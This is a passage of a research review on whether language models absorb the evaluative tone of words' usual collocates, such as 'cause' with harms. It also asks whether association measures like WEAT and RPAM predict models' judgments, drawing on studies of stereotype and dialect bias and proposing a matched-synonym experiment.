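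To find out whether the preferences still worked in the same way inside the models, they used a method called activation patching:

1. They ran a sentence through the model and saved its internal states.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject word, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference for the stereotype.
3. They put one of the saved states back and measured how much of the lost preference returned.

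Restoring the subject's state in the first layer recovered between 58% and 82% of the loss. Using states from the other version of the model, with base-model states put into the post-trained model and the reverse, worked almost exactly as well at that position. This is good evidence that post-training left these representations largely intact, at least in three small models.

The noise removed only about 40% to 85% of the preference in the base versions of those models. The rest must come from something other than the subject word. In some pairs, the stereotyped sentence may contain a word that is more likely in that position no matter who the sentence is about.

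All these results also come from comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. They show that a model has learned the pattern, but not that it would call Italians lazy if asked. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models kept favouring particular answer letters, so their low bias scores mean little. A later part of this report covers reward models, which affect what an assistant says.

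### Repeated statements and varied examples

A model can learn that two things go together without learning when they don't. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested this with 199 pairs, each matching a category with a feature, such as airplanes with "fast". Some pairs were facts about objects, some were stereotypes, and about half came from what the models tended to write.

For each pair, they measured how readily a model completes a phrase with the feature. A model that understands the connection should find "fast" most likely after "airplanes with strong engines are", and then progressively less likely in this order:

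- "airplanes are" and "red airplanes are", which should be about equal
- "airplanes with broken engines are"
- "slow airplanes are"

They tested ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details such as colour. The smallest Pythia model gave the plain phrase at least about as much probability as the version with an irrelevant detail for 71.4% of the pairs, and two of the larger models did so for 95.5%. But larger models were worse at using helpful details. A helpful detail, such as strong engines, made the related property, such as "fast", more likely than the plain phrase did for 81.9% of pairs in the smallest model and only about half in the largest ones.

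Models of every size did poorly on details that should weaken the connection. They gave "fast" a lower probability after broken engines than after an irrelevant detail at a rate close to chance. They also usually gave "fast" a higher probability after "slow airplanes are" than after "airplanes with broken engines are", probably because "slow" and "fast" appear in similar contexts, so mentioning one raises the probability of the other.

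This qualifies the earlier argument about context. A model has to use every relevant detail to reach the lowest loss, and real models don't always reach it. A habitual association could therefore persist even when the sentence gives good reason to drop it. However, the sentences in this test were very short, and a long report would give a model much more context.

Mun and colleagues then tested whether PMI between a category and its feature predicts how well a model handles the pair. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, they found no relationship (correlations between −0.05 and 0.01). In Pythia models with a billion or more, the correlation was always positive (0.07 to 0.14), but it was statistically significant only in the largest, at 0.13. In OLMo 3, it was −0.08 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger one, neither of them significant. PMI therefore seems to predict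 performance only in larger models, and only weakly, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between pairs.

How the text expressed the connection may matter more. An automatic classifier sorted excerpts from the training data by whether they stated the connection flatly, illustrated it, gave an exception, or described circumstances that strengthened or weakened it. Pairs with more flat statements tended to score slightly lower in every model, though these correlations were weak too. Blueberries and "rich in antioxidants", one of the worst-scoring pairs, had a very high PMI of 8.2, and 67% of the excerpts about them simply repeated the claim.

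Correlations in web text could have many causes, so Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They added stories about two invented categories called "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They trained different versions of the model on different kinds of story.

Training on stories that only repeated the rule taught the model something like a fixed phrase, which it could reproduce but hardly adapt. It preferred the plain phrase to one with an irrelevant detail 90% of the time, but a helpful detail such as "with no money" made "poor" more likely only 3% of the time. After training on stories in which circumstances strengthened or weakened the rule, helpful details had this effect 62% of the time, but the model preferred the plain phrase only 35% of the time.

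A mixture of all story types did best overall, with 51% of comparisons in the right order, against 47% for pure repetition and 41% for stories about exceptions. Even 51% is about what guessing would achieve. The experiment also used only two invented categories, and its error margins cover only variation between checkpoints within a run, so they don't show how much another run would differ.

The associations of "cause" come from varied sentences about particular harms, and people rarely state them as a general rule. If these findings carry over, a model's association between "cause" and harm should adapt to context more easily than a slogan repeated thousands of times in its training data. Wu and Li's finding about repeated passages suggests something similar.

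### How often must two words meet?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the number of co-occurrences at which a model begins to store a type of fact in a simple, regular form. Inside a model, a word such as "France" becomes a long list of numbers. For some relations, one formula turns the numbers for any country into numbers that lead the model to name its capital:

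o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the list for the country, o is the list from which the model produces its answer, and W and b are the same for every country. When such a formula works, the relation has a linear representation.

They tested it by editing the model's representations. For instance, they edited the representation of Miles Davis and checked whether the model then named the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear when such edits succeeded more than 90% of the time.

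Relations reached that level once their pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for GPT-J with 6 billion, and 4,000 times for OLMo with 1 billion. In OLMo, whose checkpoints could be tested, it made no difference whether the model reached the count early or late in training. The success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms occurred together, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for how often each occurred separately.

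A model can learn an association from fewer co-occurrences than these. When the prompt included a few examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, even though each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The edits worked only 44% of the time for that relation. So a model can use an association long before it stores it in this form.

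Low frequency is unlikely to be an obstacle for a common prosodic word. In the invented corpus used earlier, "damage" follows "cause" 400 times in 100 million words. At that rate, a trillion-word corpus would contain four million examples. But "cause" has no single correct continuation, as France has a single capital, so there is no obvious formula of this kind to look for. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations for a similar reason. They note that models associate pilots with men, but that "pilot" does not lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris".

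## Do models judge neutral words by their usual company?

Models associate neutral words with the words that usually appear near them, but there is very little evidence that this changes how they judge anything else. A model might rate "cause" as unpleasant, or complete "The policy caused…" with something bad. It might also judge a policy more harshly when a report says it "caused" a result than when the report says it "produced" the same result. Only this last effect would show that a value judgment depends on prosody.

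The obvious test is to repeat Hauser's experiments with "caused" and "produced" on language models. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. The experiments below approximate this test in different ways.

### Rating words on request

Models are good at reproducing people's ratings of words. *SenseRel* (Cassotti, Baes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English words with several senses, such as "geek", which can mean a socially awkward person or an enthusiastic expert. Two psychology researchers and four models rated the valence of each sense as low, neutral or high, using its dictionary definition and an example sentence. The models' gaps in valence between two senses of a word correlated with the human gaps at 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.85 and 0.73 for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

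The choice of words made high correlations easier to reach. The test used only the 508 pairs of senses, out of 952, on which both researchers agreed. Cassotti and colleagues had also picked pairs that an earlier model predicted would differ strongly, whereas words with semantic prosody sit near the middle of the scale. The definitions helped too, since GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.79 when it was given only the example sentences. A definition of "cause" as making something happen gives a model little basis for rating the word unpleasant, whatever the model has learned about the word's collocates.

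The models did much worse when they had to compare two senses directly and say whether the difference was big, small or absent. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.61 and DeepSeek's was 0.41. When testing "caused" against "produced", it is therefore better to ask about each word separately.

In a 2025 article in *Cognition & Emotion*, Combs, Dametto and Blaison found that three models' ratings correlated strongly with human ones in English, French and German, but tended to be too extreme. This matters for prosodic words because people rate "restore" slightly higher than "cause", and a model could exaggerate that difference, making it look like an effect of the collocates. Cassotti and colleagues also point out that models' training data may include the published ratings, so a neutral rating for "cause" could be reproduced from that data.

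These problems affect the one rating test that used prosodic words. Apsel and Jones found that none of the four models rated the four positive prosodic verbs significantly differently from the four negative ones. But the test statistics correspond to large gaps, of 0.8 to 2.0 standard deviations. All four gaps have the same sign, presumably because the models rated the positive verbs higher.

Claude Opus 4.1 showed the largest gap. The paper reports a p-value of 0.069 for it, but the six degrees of freedom it lists would give about 0.03, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The reported value fits three degrees of freedom, which a correction for unequal variances could produce.

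So the models may well rate these verbs differently, but that wouldn't show an effect of collocates. Human ratings of the same eight verbs differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the models could be reproducing those ratings accurately.

The pairing task is better evidence of an association. Each model attached one of two verbs, such as "restore" and "cause", to each of twelve nouns, such as "joy" and "nightmares". The score is the share of pleasant nouns given the positive verb, plus the share of unpleasant nouns given the negative verb, minus 1. A model that matched five of the six pleasant nouns and four of the six unpleasant ones would score 0.5, and one with no preference would average 0. Over 200 runs, the average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero.

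However, a model could get a positive score just by choosing natural phrases. "Cause nightmares" and "restore joy" are ordinary English, while "restore nightmares" is odd. The task therefore shows that models can match words that usually go together, which doesn't require evaluating anything.

### Continuing in the same tone

A model that has learned a word's usual company might also write in a matching tone. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, tested how slanted wording affects early OpenAI models. They used sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten to remove a slant. For example, in a sentence about romantic comedies sometimes being "dismissed" as "chick flicks", an editor changed "dismissed" to "called". After removing trivial edits, they had 11,735 pairs of original and edited sentences. They had GPT-2 write three continuations of each sentence.

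The continuations of slanted sentences contained more emotional language. On average, 5.0% of their words were on a list of positive words and 4.9% on a list of negative words, compared with 4.0% and 3.8% after the neutral versions. Patel and Pavlick found no clear trend with model size, and the difference in wording affected even the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

Most of this has little to do with prosody in the strict sense. "Claimed" casts doubt on a statement, and "dismissed" expresses a low opinion, so a reader can see the slant without knowing the words' collocates. Some edits also changed as many as five words. Positive and negative words both increased, perhaps because the sentences had slants in both directions. To show an effect of prosody, researchers would have to find that words with unpleasant collocates lead specifically to unpleasant continuations.

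Even that result would be about prediction, not judgment, because slanted articles usually continue in slanted prose.

### Picking up a tone within one conversation

The invented words from Snefjella and colleagues' experiments avoid one of these difficulties because they have no established meaning or collocates. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Zero-Shot Language Learning*, gave nine of these words to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Baidu's Ernie Bot 3.5. The study later appeared in *Acta Psychologica Sinica* as Wu and Wang (2026).

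In each session, a model read 45 short passages, five for each word. Some sessions used five different passages for a word, and others repeated one passage five times. In one pleasant passage, a wonderful teacher performs at an exciting concert, and the invented word names the instrument she plays. In the unpleasant version, the teacher is annoying and the concert is horrible. The model then rated each word from 1 to 9 and, after some vocabulary tests, wrote a sentence with it. Each model completed 306 sessions, each in a new conversation.

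All four models gave the highest ratings to words from pleasant passages and the lowest to words from unpleasant ones. Every difference was significant (p < 0.0001), but Wu and Wang give the average ratings only in a chart. They also used a program to score the tone of sentences the models wrote. For three models, these scores followed the same order as the ratings. Ernie Bot wrote less pleasant sentences with words from unpleasant passages, but its sentences with words from pleasant and neutral passages had the same tone. Llama showed the largest effect.

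The 306 sessions are not comparable to 306 people, because they are repeated runs of one model on the same nine words.

The passages were also still in the conversation when the model answered. In a spelling test, three of the models recognised the invented words perfectly and Llama got 98.8% right, which suggests that they could consult the text directly. When a word appears next to "annoying" and "horrible", there is an obvious basis for a low rating. As with human readers, the rating could also be a sensible guess about the object the word names.

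Unlike pretraining, a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so whatever the model learned about an invented word is lost when the conversation ends. Wu and Wang's result therefore shows that models can pick up a word's tone from a passage in the conversation, but not that pretraining has given "cause" a lasting negative tone, or that such a tone would affect a judgment about something else.

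### Does "improve" suggest "add"?

Researchers have studied one pattern in both English text and the choices models make. People who want to improve something tend to add to it, even when removing something would be simpler. Winter, Fischer and colleagues (*More is Better*, 2023) looked for the same preference in the English language. In a large American corpus, "add" is 200 times as common as "subtract", and "more" is 2.4 times as common as "less".

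Winter and colleagues also examined verbs of change, such as "modify" and "transform", and verbs of improvement, such as "enhance". In word embeddings, all of them were closer to "add" and "increase" than to "subtract" and "decrease". Most English verbs are too, but these leaned further towards addition, on average, than about four-fifths of a sample of 8,813 verbs. They compare this to semantic prosody, because a verb like "change" does not seem to be about adding until someone examines its use.

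It is less clear that the words for adding have a positive prosody. Winter and colleagues had data on surrounding words for only four pairs, such as "more" and "less". The addition word appeared among more pleasant words in every pair, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero.

The same preference appeared in GPT-3's predictions. After a phrase such as "I suggest we modify this by", GPT-3 gave "adding" an average of about 2.8 times the probability of "removing". With verbs of improvement, the ratio was about 14, but those verbs included "augment" and "embellish", which already mean adding something, so their meaning explains part of the gap.

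Winter and colleagues also measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to "good" as a description of a word's connotation. This probability was about three times as high for addition words as for subtraction words. (The paper labels these figures "bad" at one point, apparently by mistake.) However, it averaged only about 1 in 2,000 even for addition words, so the comparison is between two very unlikely continuations.

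In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, so both "abba" and "bb" were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a letter, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5% of its correct answers. The researchers wrote "add or remove" in half of the prompts and "remove or add" in the other half to rule out an effect of word order.

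In another task, the models had to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height. Claude added a brick every time and GPT-3.5 did so in 76% of its correct answers, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 removed one 98% of the time. All these models learned from large amounts of English, so the frequency of "add" cannot determine the choice by itself. The prompt also asked for "the fewest number of pieces", which could be a reason to remove a brick. Neither task varied the verb in the instruction, so the results cannot show that a particular word led a model to add.

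In *Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction on Additive and Subtractive*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and human participants to either "edit" or "improve" a 76-word summary of a newspaper article. The result could not be between 64 and 88 words long. GPT-4 made the summary longer in 76% of runs with "edit" and 96% with "improve". People did so 65% and 73% of the time, but this difference was not significant. In a second task, about making a grid symmetrical, replacing "change" with "improve" had no significant effect on GPT-4 or on people.

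The summary task comes closest to testing prosody, because changing only one verb in the prompt changed GPT-4's choices. But "improve" is an openly positive word, and it asks for something different from "edit". GPT-4 also followed the length rule more often with "improve" (67% of runs) than with "edit" (18%). In the other 82% of "edit" runs, the summary stayed within 12 words of its original length, so a difference of a word or two could determine whether it counted as longer or shorter.

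All the models in these studies of addition date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A test with matched synonyms

Researchers could test whether prosody affects a model's judgments by replacing words with near-synonyms, as Hauser did, but with many more words. They could start with the 307 candidates from Hauser and Schwarz's rough count and look for about 50 pairs, such as "cause" and "produce" or "restore" and "bring back". The words in a pair should differ in collocate valence but have similar frequency and human ratings, and people should find either word acceptable in the test sentences.

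The number of pairs matters more than the number of runs. With eight pairs, the correlation between collocate valence and the model's judgments would have to exceed 0.7 to be significant. With 47 pairs, the experiment would detect a true correlation of 0.4 about four times out of five. Another 50 pairs of synonyms with similar collocates would show how much a model's answer changes from swapping words alone.

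OLMo would be a good model to use because researchers could calculate collocate valence from its published training data and compare its base and post-trained versions.

Each pair would appear in three kinds of text:

- a sentence about an invented outcome, such as "The drug caused endocrination"
- a sentence about a familiar outcome, such as weight loss
- a detailed report that gives the drug's benefits, side effects and cost

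Some sentences should begin with the drug and others with the outcome, to test whether the effect depends on how close the verb is to the question. The order of the answer options should vary too. Each conversation should include only one of the verbs, because models are poor at direct comparisons and including both might reveal the purpose of the test.

Because base models don't reliably answer questions, both versions would get the same text, ending with "Overall, the drug is". The researchers would then read off the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

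J = log P(good) − log P(bad)

effect = J with "produced" − J with "caused"

Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 6% and "bad" 4% after "produced", and gives each 5% after "caused". J is 0.41 for "produced" and 0 for "caused", so the effect is 0.41. The post-trained version should also rate the drug in a normal answer, since that is what users would see.

A regression across all the pairs would separate the influence of collocates from that of the words themselves:

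effect = a + b × (gap in collocate valence) + c × (gap in the words' own ratings) + d × (gap in frequency) + error

If judgments depend on prosody, b should be positive.

"Ease" and "lack" are critical because their collocates and their meanings point in opposite directions. The researchers could compare "eased" with "reduced", and "lacked" with "had no". They should ask separately about endocrination and about the drug or patient, since the two explanations agree about endocrination and disagree about the rest:

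| Sentence | What the model judges | If the verb's collocates affect every judgment | If the model follows the phrase's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug eased endocrination" | Endocrination | Worse | Worse |
| "The drug eased endocrination" | The drug | Worse | Better |
| "The patient lacked endocrination" | Endocrination | Better | Better |
| "The patient lacked endocrination" | The patient's condition | Better | Worse |

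A model that rates the drug more favorably because it "eased" endocrination is responding to the writer's implied view that endocrination is a problem, not just to collocates.

Some of the prompts should also say that a coin toss decided the verb. If the effect appears with invented outcomes but disappears when the prompt mentions the coin toss or uses the detailed report, that would suggest the model uses the verb as a clue to missing facts. It would be worrying if the effect persisted in the detailed report even when a coin toss chose the verb.

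A nonsignificant b would not count against the hypothesis, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The researchers should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. They might choose shifts of less than two percentage points from an even chance of "good", or about 0.08 on the scale of J. If the 95% interval for a typical prosodic pair lay entirely within that range, the hypothesis would fail for that model. If the effect appeared only after post-training, the collocations in the pretraining text would be a less likely source.

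## Do measured associations predict what a model chooses?

Measured associations sometimes predict what a model chooses, mainly when the choice closely resembles the test that measured the association. Nobody seems to have checked this for prosodic words, so the evidence comes from studies of social groups and of openly pleasant or unpleasant words.

Whether associations predict choices matters because a model can link "cause" with unpleasant words without using that link to judge anything. It would be more worrying if a stronger link went with harsher judgments of whatever "caused" something. Researchers who study social bias face the same problem. A hate-speech filter that wrongly removes Black users' posts does obvious harm, but *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that it is unclear what harm a biased embedding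 score captures.

### Embedding scores and errors in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known negative result in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, a similar program that also uses parts of words. They scored the embeddings with WEAT and then built working programs that used them.

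One program worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, and a program that links farming with men may get this wrong. The other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Bias in these programs meant a gap in accuracy, such as missing more abuse aimed at women than abuse aimed at men.

To get enough data, the researchers raised and lowered the bias in the embeddings. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that either fitted a stereotype or went against it. The other moved the embeddings of chosen words closer together or further apart after training. If WEAT predicted the programs' behaviour, the accuracy gaps should have grown and shrunk with the WEAT scores.

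No such pattern held consistently across hundreds of models. The pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. For English hate speech, when the gap was measured by the share of abuse that the program caught, moving the embeddings produced a moderate positive correlation between WEAT and the gap, while changing the training text produced a moderate negative one. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed a positive correlation overall.

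Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test applications directly, though they still consider WEAT a good way to describe human texts.

Part of the problem may be that the English WEAT lists, which covered links between gender and careers, science, family and the arts, did not match the content of every task. The researchers explain the better result on the pronoun task by saying that these links help a program decide whether "she" is the farmer. There is much less reason for them to affect whether a program recognises an insult. But matching the content was not enough, since fastText showed no correlation even on the pronoun task.

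All these programs were also trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, and that training could have overridden what the embeddings contributed. A model that writes its own answers might behave differently.

### Measuring associations in generative models

A model that generates text represents "cause" differently in different sentences, so it has no single embedding for the word. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2. They computed a single-word WEAT score for each word's representation at each of the model's twelve layers and correlated the scores with human valence ratings.

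Each word appeared in four kinds of context: a random sentence from Reddit, the nearly empty sentence "This is ___", a sentence that matched the word's valence, and one that clashed with it. A pleasant word might appear after "It is very unpleasant to think of", for example. In layer 8, the correlation was almost the same in the random, empty and clashing contexts. By layer 11, it was 0.76 in the empty context and 0.55 in the clashing one.

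The model's later layers mix a word's own valence with that of its sentence. A researcher who measured the valence of "cause" in ordinary sentences would therefore partly be measuring the valence of nearby words such as "damage" and "disease".

In the top layer, the correlation fell to 0.32 even in the empty context. Wolfe and Caliskan traced this to a few very large internal values, which seemed to carry grammatical information for predicting the next word. Removing the influence of these values raised the correlation to 0.76 and made eight of ten WEAT biases stronger. An association score can therefore be low because of poor measurement, even when the association is strong.

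Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, avoid internal representations and use the model's predictions. RPAM stands for Relative Probability Association Metric. To test a single word such as "cause", they give the model this prompt:

These words are associated: cause and

They then look at how likely each word on a fixed list is to come next. For phrases and sentences, a second prompt puts the text after "This is" and asks for an associated word in the same way. The formula is

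p(v, t) = e^z(v, t) / Σ e^z(u, t)

Here t is the word under test, v is one of the listed words, and z is the model's raw score for a word as the next word. The sum runs over every word u on the list. The result is the probability of v if the next word has to come from the list. The valence measure compares the probabilities of WEAT's 25 pleasant words with those of its 25 unpleasant words.

Suppose the list has only four words. After the prompt with "cause", a model gives "health" a probability of 0.2%, "peace" 0.1%, "death" 0.9% and "cancer" 0.8%. Dividing each by their total, 2%, gives normalised values of 0.10, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40. The average is 0.075 for the pleasant words and 0.425 for the unpleasant ones, a difference of −0.35. If another verb made all four words ten times less likely, the raw difference would be a tenth as large, but the normalised difference would still be −0.35.

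Normalising the scores had a large effect. In GPT-2, scores from the second prompt correlated with human valence ratings at 0.85 with normalisation and 0.02 without it. For the first prompt, the correlations were 0.79 and −0.37.

Hodel and colleagues compared model scores with human ratings and report rank correlations of about 0.70 for two versions of Mistral-7B and 0.67 for GPT-2. Rank correlations compare only the order of the words. Most of the 399 words tested were very pleasant or very unpleasant. Prosodic words are near the middle of the scale, where a measure that easily separates "rainbow" from "vomit" could still be unreliable. The researchers also chose their prompts partly by how well GPT-2's scores matched human ratings, so the GPT-2 figure is probably somewhat too high.

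RPAM also gave a score in the expected direction for all ten original WEAT comparisons in all three models. But people show a known bias on all ten, so a measure that wrongly showed such a bias everywhere would have given the same result.

### Predicting answers about the same words

To test whether RPAM predicts what a model writes, Hodel and colleagues had each model rate or classify the words or phrases they had scored with RPAM. One version of Mistral rated words from 1 to 5 for pleasantness, and the other models classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how well RPAM and human judgments each matched the models' answers.

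| Model and task | Measure | Match with RPAM | Match with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 398 words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, 804 review phrases | F1 (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 trained for this task, 856 review phrases | F1 (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The scores do predict these answers, and Hodel and colleagues take this as evidence that association scores can predict behaviour after all. But this task is much easier than the one Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues set, because asking whether "vomit" goes with unpleasant words is almost the same as asking how unpleasant "vomit" is. In both Mistral tests, human judgments also matched the model's answers better than its own association scores did, so the scores may add little to what anyone could guess from the words.

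Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, tried to read a model's preference from its internal state. They asked models which of two words was more positive, such as "sad" or "happy", and recorded the internal representation of each word. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the preferred word from those representations:

log [P(a preferred) / P(b preferred)] = θ · (h_a − h_b)

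Here h_a and h_b are the lists of numbers that represent the two words, and θ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The probe gives each word a score, and a wider gap between the scores makes the preference more certain. A gap of 0 means each word has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring word has a 73% chance.

The researchers tested thirteen models on moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and pairs of numbers. The probe learned from the model's own answers for seven models and from human labels for the other six. The probe made 27% fewer errors than WEAT, with an average accuracy of about 88% instead of 84%.

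Most of that gain came from numbers, where the probe led by 7.9 percentage points. WEAT needs one fixed list of positive items and one of negative items, but six doesn't belong permanently on either list because it is greater than one and less than seven. For emotion words, which are closest to what collocate valence measures, the probe's average lead was only about one point.

Tang and colleagues then applied the probes to comparisons of countries, religions and political views. Mistral's probe ranked European countries above African ones in 65.6% of pairs, although the model itself declined to choose. Ten of the thirteen models leaned the same way. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the abstract and results table both report a leaning towards Europe.) GPT-J, an older model, leaned towards left-wing ideologies in 71.3% of pairs. A version trained further on a far-right discussion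 board did so in only 44.7%, so training text can change this kind of leaning.

When a model refuses to answer, there is no choice to compare with the probe's prediction. The 88% figure applies only to harmless questions about which word is more positive, so we can't infer from it whether a model with a pro-European probe score would treat a European applicant better.

### From word pairings to decisions about people

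In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared associations with decisions in eight assistants, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, on 98% of ambiguous questions it correctly answered that there was not enough information.

Their word association test gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names or group labels next to each. The score works like the one for pairing "restore" and "cause" with nouns in the previous section, so a completely stereotyped answer scores 1. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. The researchers found biases for 19 of 21 stereotypes across the models.

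In the decision test, the model first wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a White candidate for an executive job. When assigning two workshops to a married couple, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. The models as a group made stereotyped assignments more often than chance, again for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word lists.

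Bai and colleagues then used GPT-4's association scores to predict its decisions. Each one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 3.4. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of a discriminatory decision would be 73% at a score of 1. Scores from OpenAI's embedding models predicted the decisions less well, but the researchers used these separate models only because GPT-4's own embeddings were not available.

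This is a better answer to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues than rating the same words again, because the model had to assign people to roles. Bai and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed links between associations and choices because their association tests and applications covered different things. Matching the two more closely also makes the choices easier to predict. In one test, the model associated Black or White people with words such as "painful" and "joyful", and then chose which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". They acknowledge that this similarity between the tasks may limit how well the result applies to real decisions.

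Another problem with the 2.68 figure is that it comes from putting both tasks in one prompt, with the word list first. GPT-4 therefore had its own pairings in context when it made the decision, and it may have matched the decision to them. Running the tasks in separate conversations would remove that influence. Researchers could then test whether the stereotypes with the highest association scores also produce the most biased decisions.

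The decision test also required a choice between two people, so even a slight bias could decide the answer. When the prompt gave GPT-4 only one profile and asked for a yes or no, its answers were less biased. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. Some difference remained for unfavourable roles, where the average yes-to-no measure was 0.85 for members of marginalised groups and 0.59 for others. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that direct comparison also strengthens bias when models rate people who wrote tweets.

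The association test has since produced similar results in other models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied it to seven, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". These models are also much less advanced than current ones.

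It is less clear whether the test reveals anything hidden. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a version in which 80 people paired words with names. They scored an average of 0.84 out of a possible 1, and many gave completely stereotyped answers. The study concludes that the test mostly measured explicit attitudes indirectly. People had time to work out which words went with which group, and a model can also recognise a familiar stereotype. A high score may therefore show that a model knows the stereotype, which is weaker evidence about how it will treat people.

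### Judging people by how they write

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested models' judgments of people without naming any group. They gave the models tweets in African American English or standardised American English and asked about the people who wrote them. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

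The researchers first measured associations by comparing the probabilities of adjectives after prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". Across twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives linked with African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

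They then asked the models to make decisions:

- **Jobs.** The models linked speakers of African American English less with jobs such as professor and economist, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. The strength of a job's link with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige.
- **Convictions.** In an invented trial for an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant's text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardised English.
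- **Sentences.** When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standardised English.

These percentages combine the paired tweets with a second set in which the topics also differed. Hofmann and colleagues say the two sets gave consistent results overall. They also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

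This is stronger evidence than Bai's that a pattern of language can affect a judgment about something else, because nobody asked the model to pair words with groups first. However, the defendant's text was the only evidence in the trials, and the difference of five to seven points might shrink in a case with witnesses and forensic reports.

For most of the models, the researchers also read the verdict from the probabilities of words such as "convicted" and "acquitted". An older model such as GPT-2 may be predicting what a court would do rather than judging what the defendant deserves. The difference would matter little to a defendant if a court relied on the output, but only the second is a value judgment.

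Hofmann and colleagues measured adjectives and decisions separately and showed that dialect affects both. They did not show that the adjectives predict the decisions, for instance by checking whether the tweets that made "lazy" most likely also led to the most convictions. Dialect could affect verdicts through something other than the associations measured by the adjectives.

### Applying this to prosodic words

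Hofmann's paired tweets, like the paired reports with "produced" and "caused" proposed in the previous section, differ only in wording. The dialect results show that wording can affect a model's answers even when nothing in the prompt points to the bias.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because openly stated beliefs could explain part of it, as with the other stereotypes discussed earlier. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learned the dialect stereotypes from web text, including parodies of African American English, but they didn't trace the stereotypes to particular passages.

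Models also see African American English less often than the word "cause". According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, so a few hostile sources could strongly affect how a model interprets it. "Cause" appears in so many kinds of text that no small group of writers could have much influence on how a model interprets the word.

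A biased choice may also arise from something other than the training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases as they try out options and adapt to the results. To attribute a choice to prosody, a researcher would have to show that the corpus pattern predicts the model's association and that the association predicts the choice.

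The experiment with 50 pairs of synonyms in the previous section could test both links. The researchers would calculate an RPAM score for each verb and check whether collocate valence predicts it. They would then check whether the gap in RPAM scores within a pair predicts the gap in judgments, using separate conversations for the two measurements. They should leave common collocates off the word lists, because otherwise part of the RPAM score would reflect how often the verb and those words appear together. For example, WEAT's unpleasant list contains "death" and "cancer", two of the ten words that most often follow "cause", and its pleasant list contains "health", which often follows "restore".

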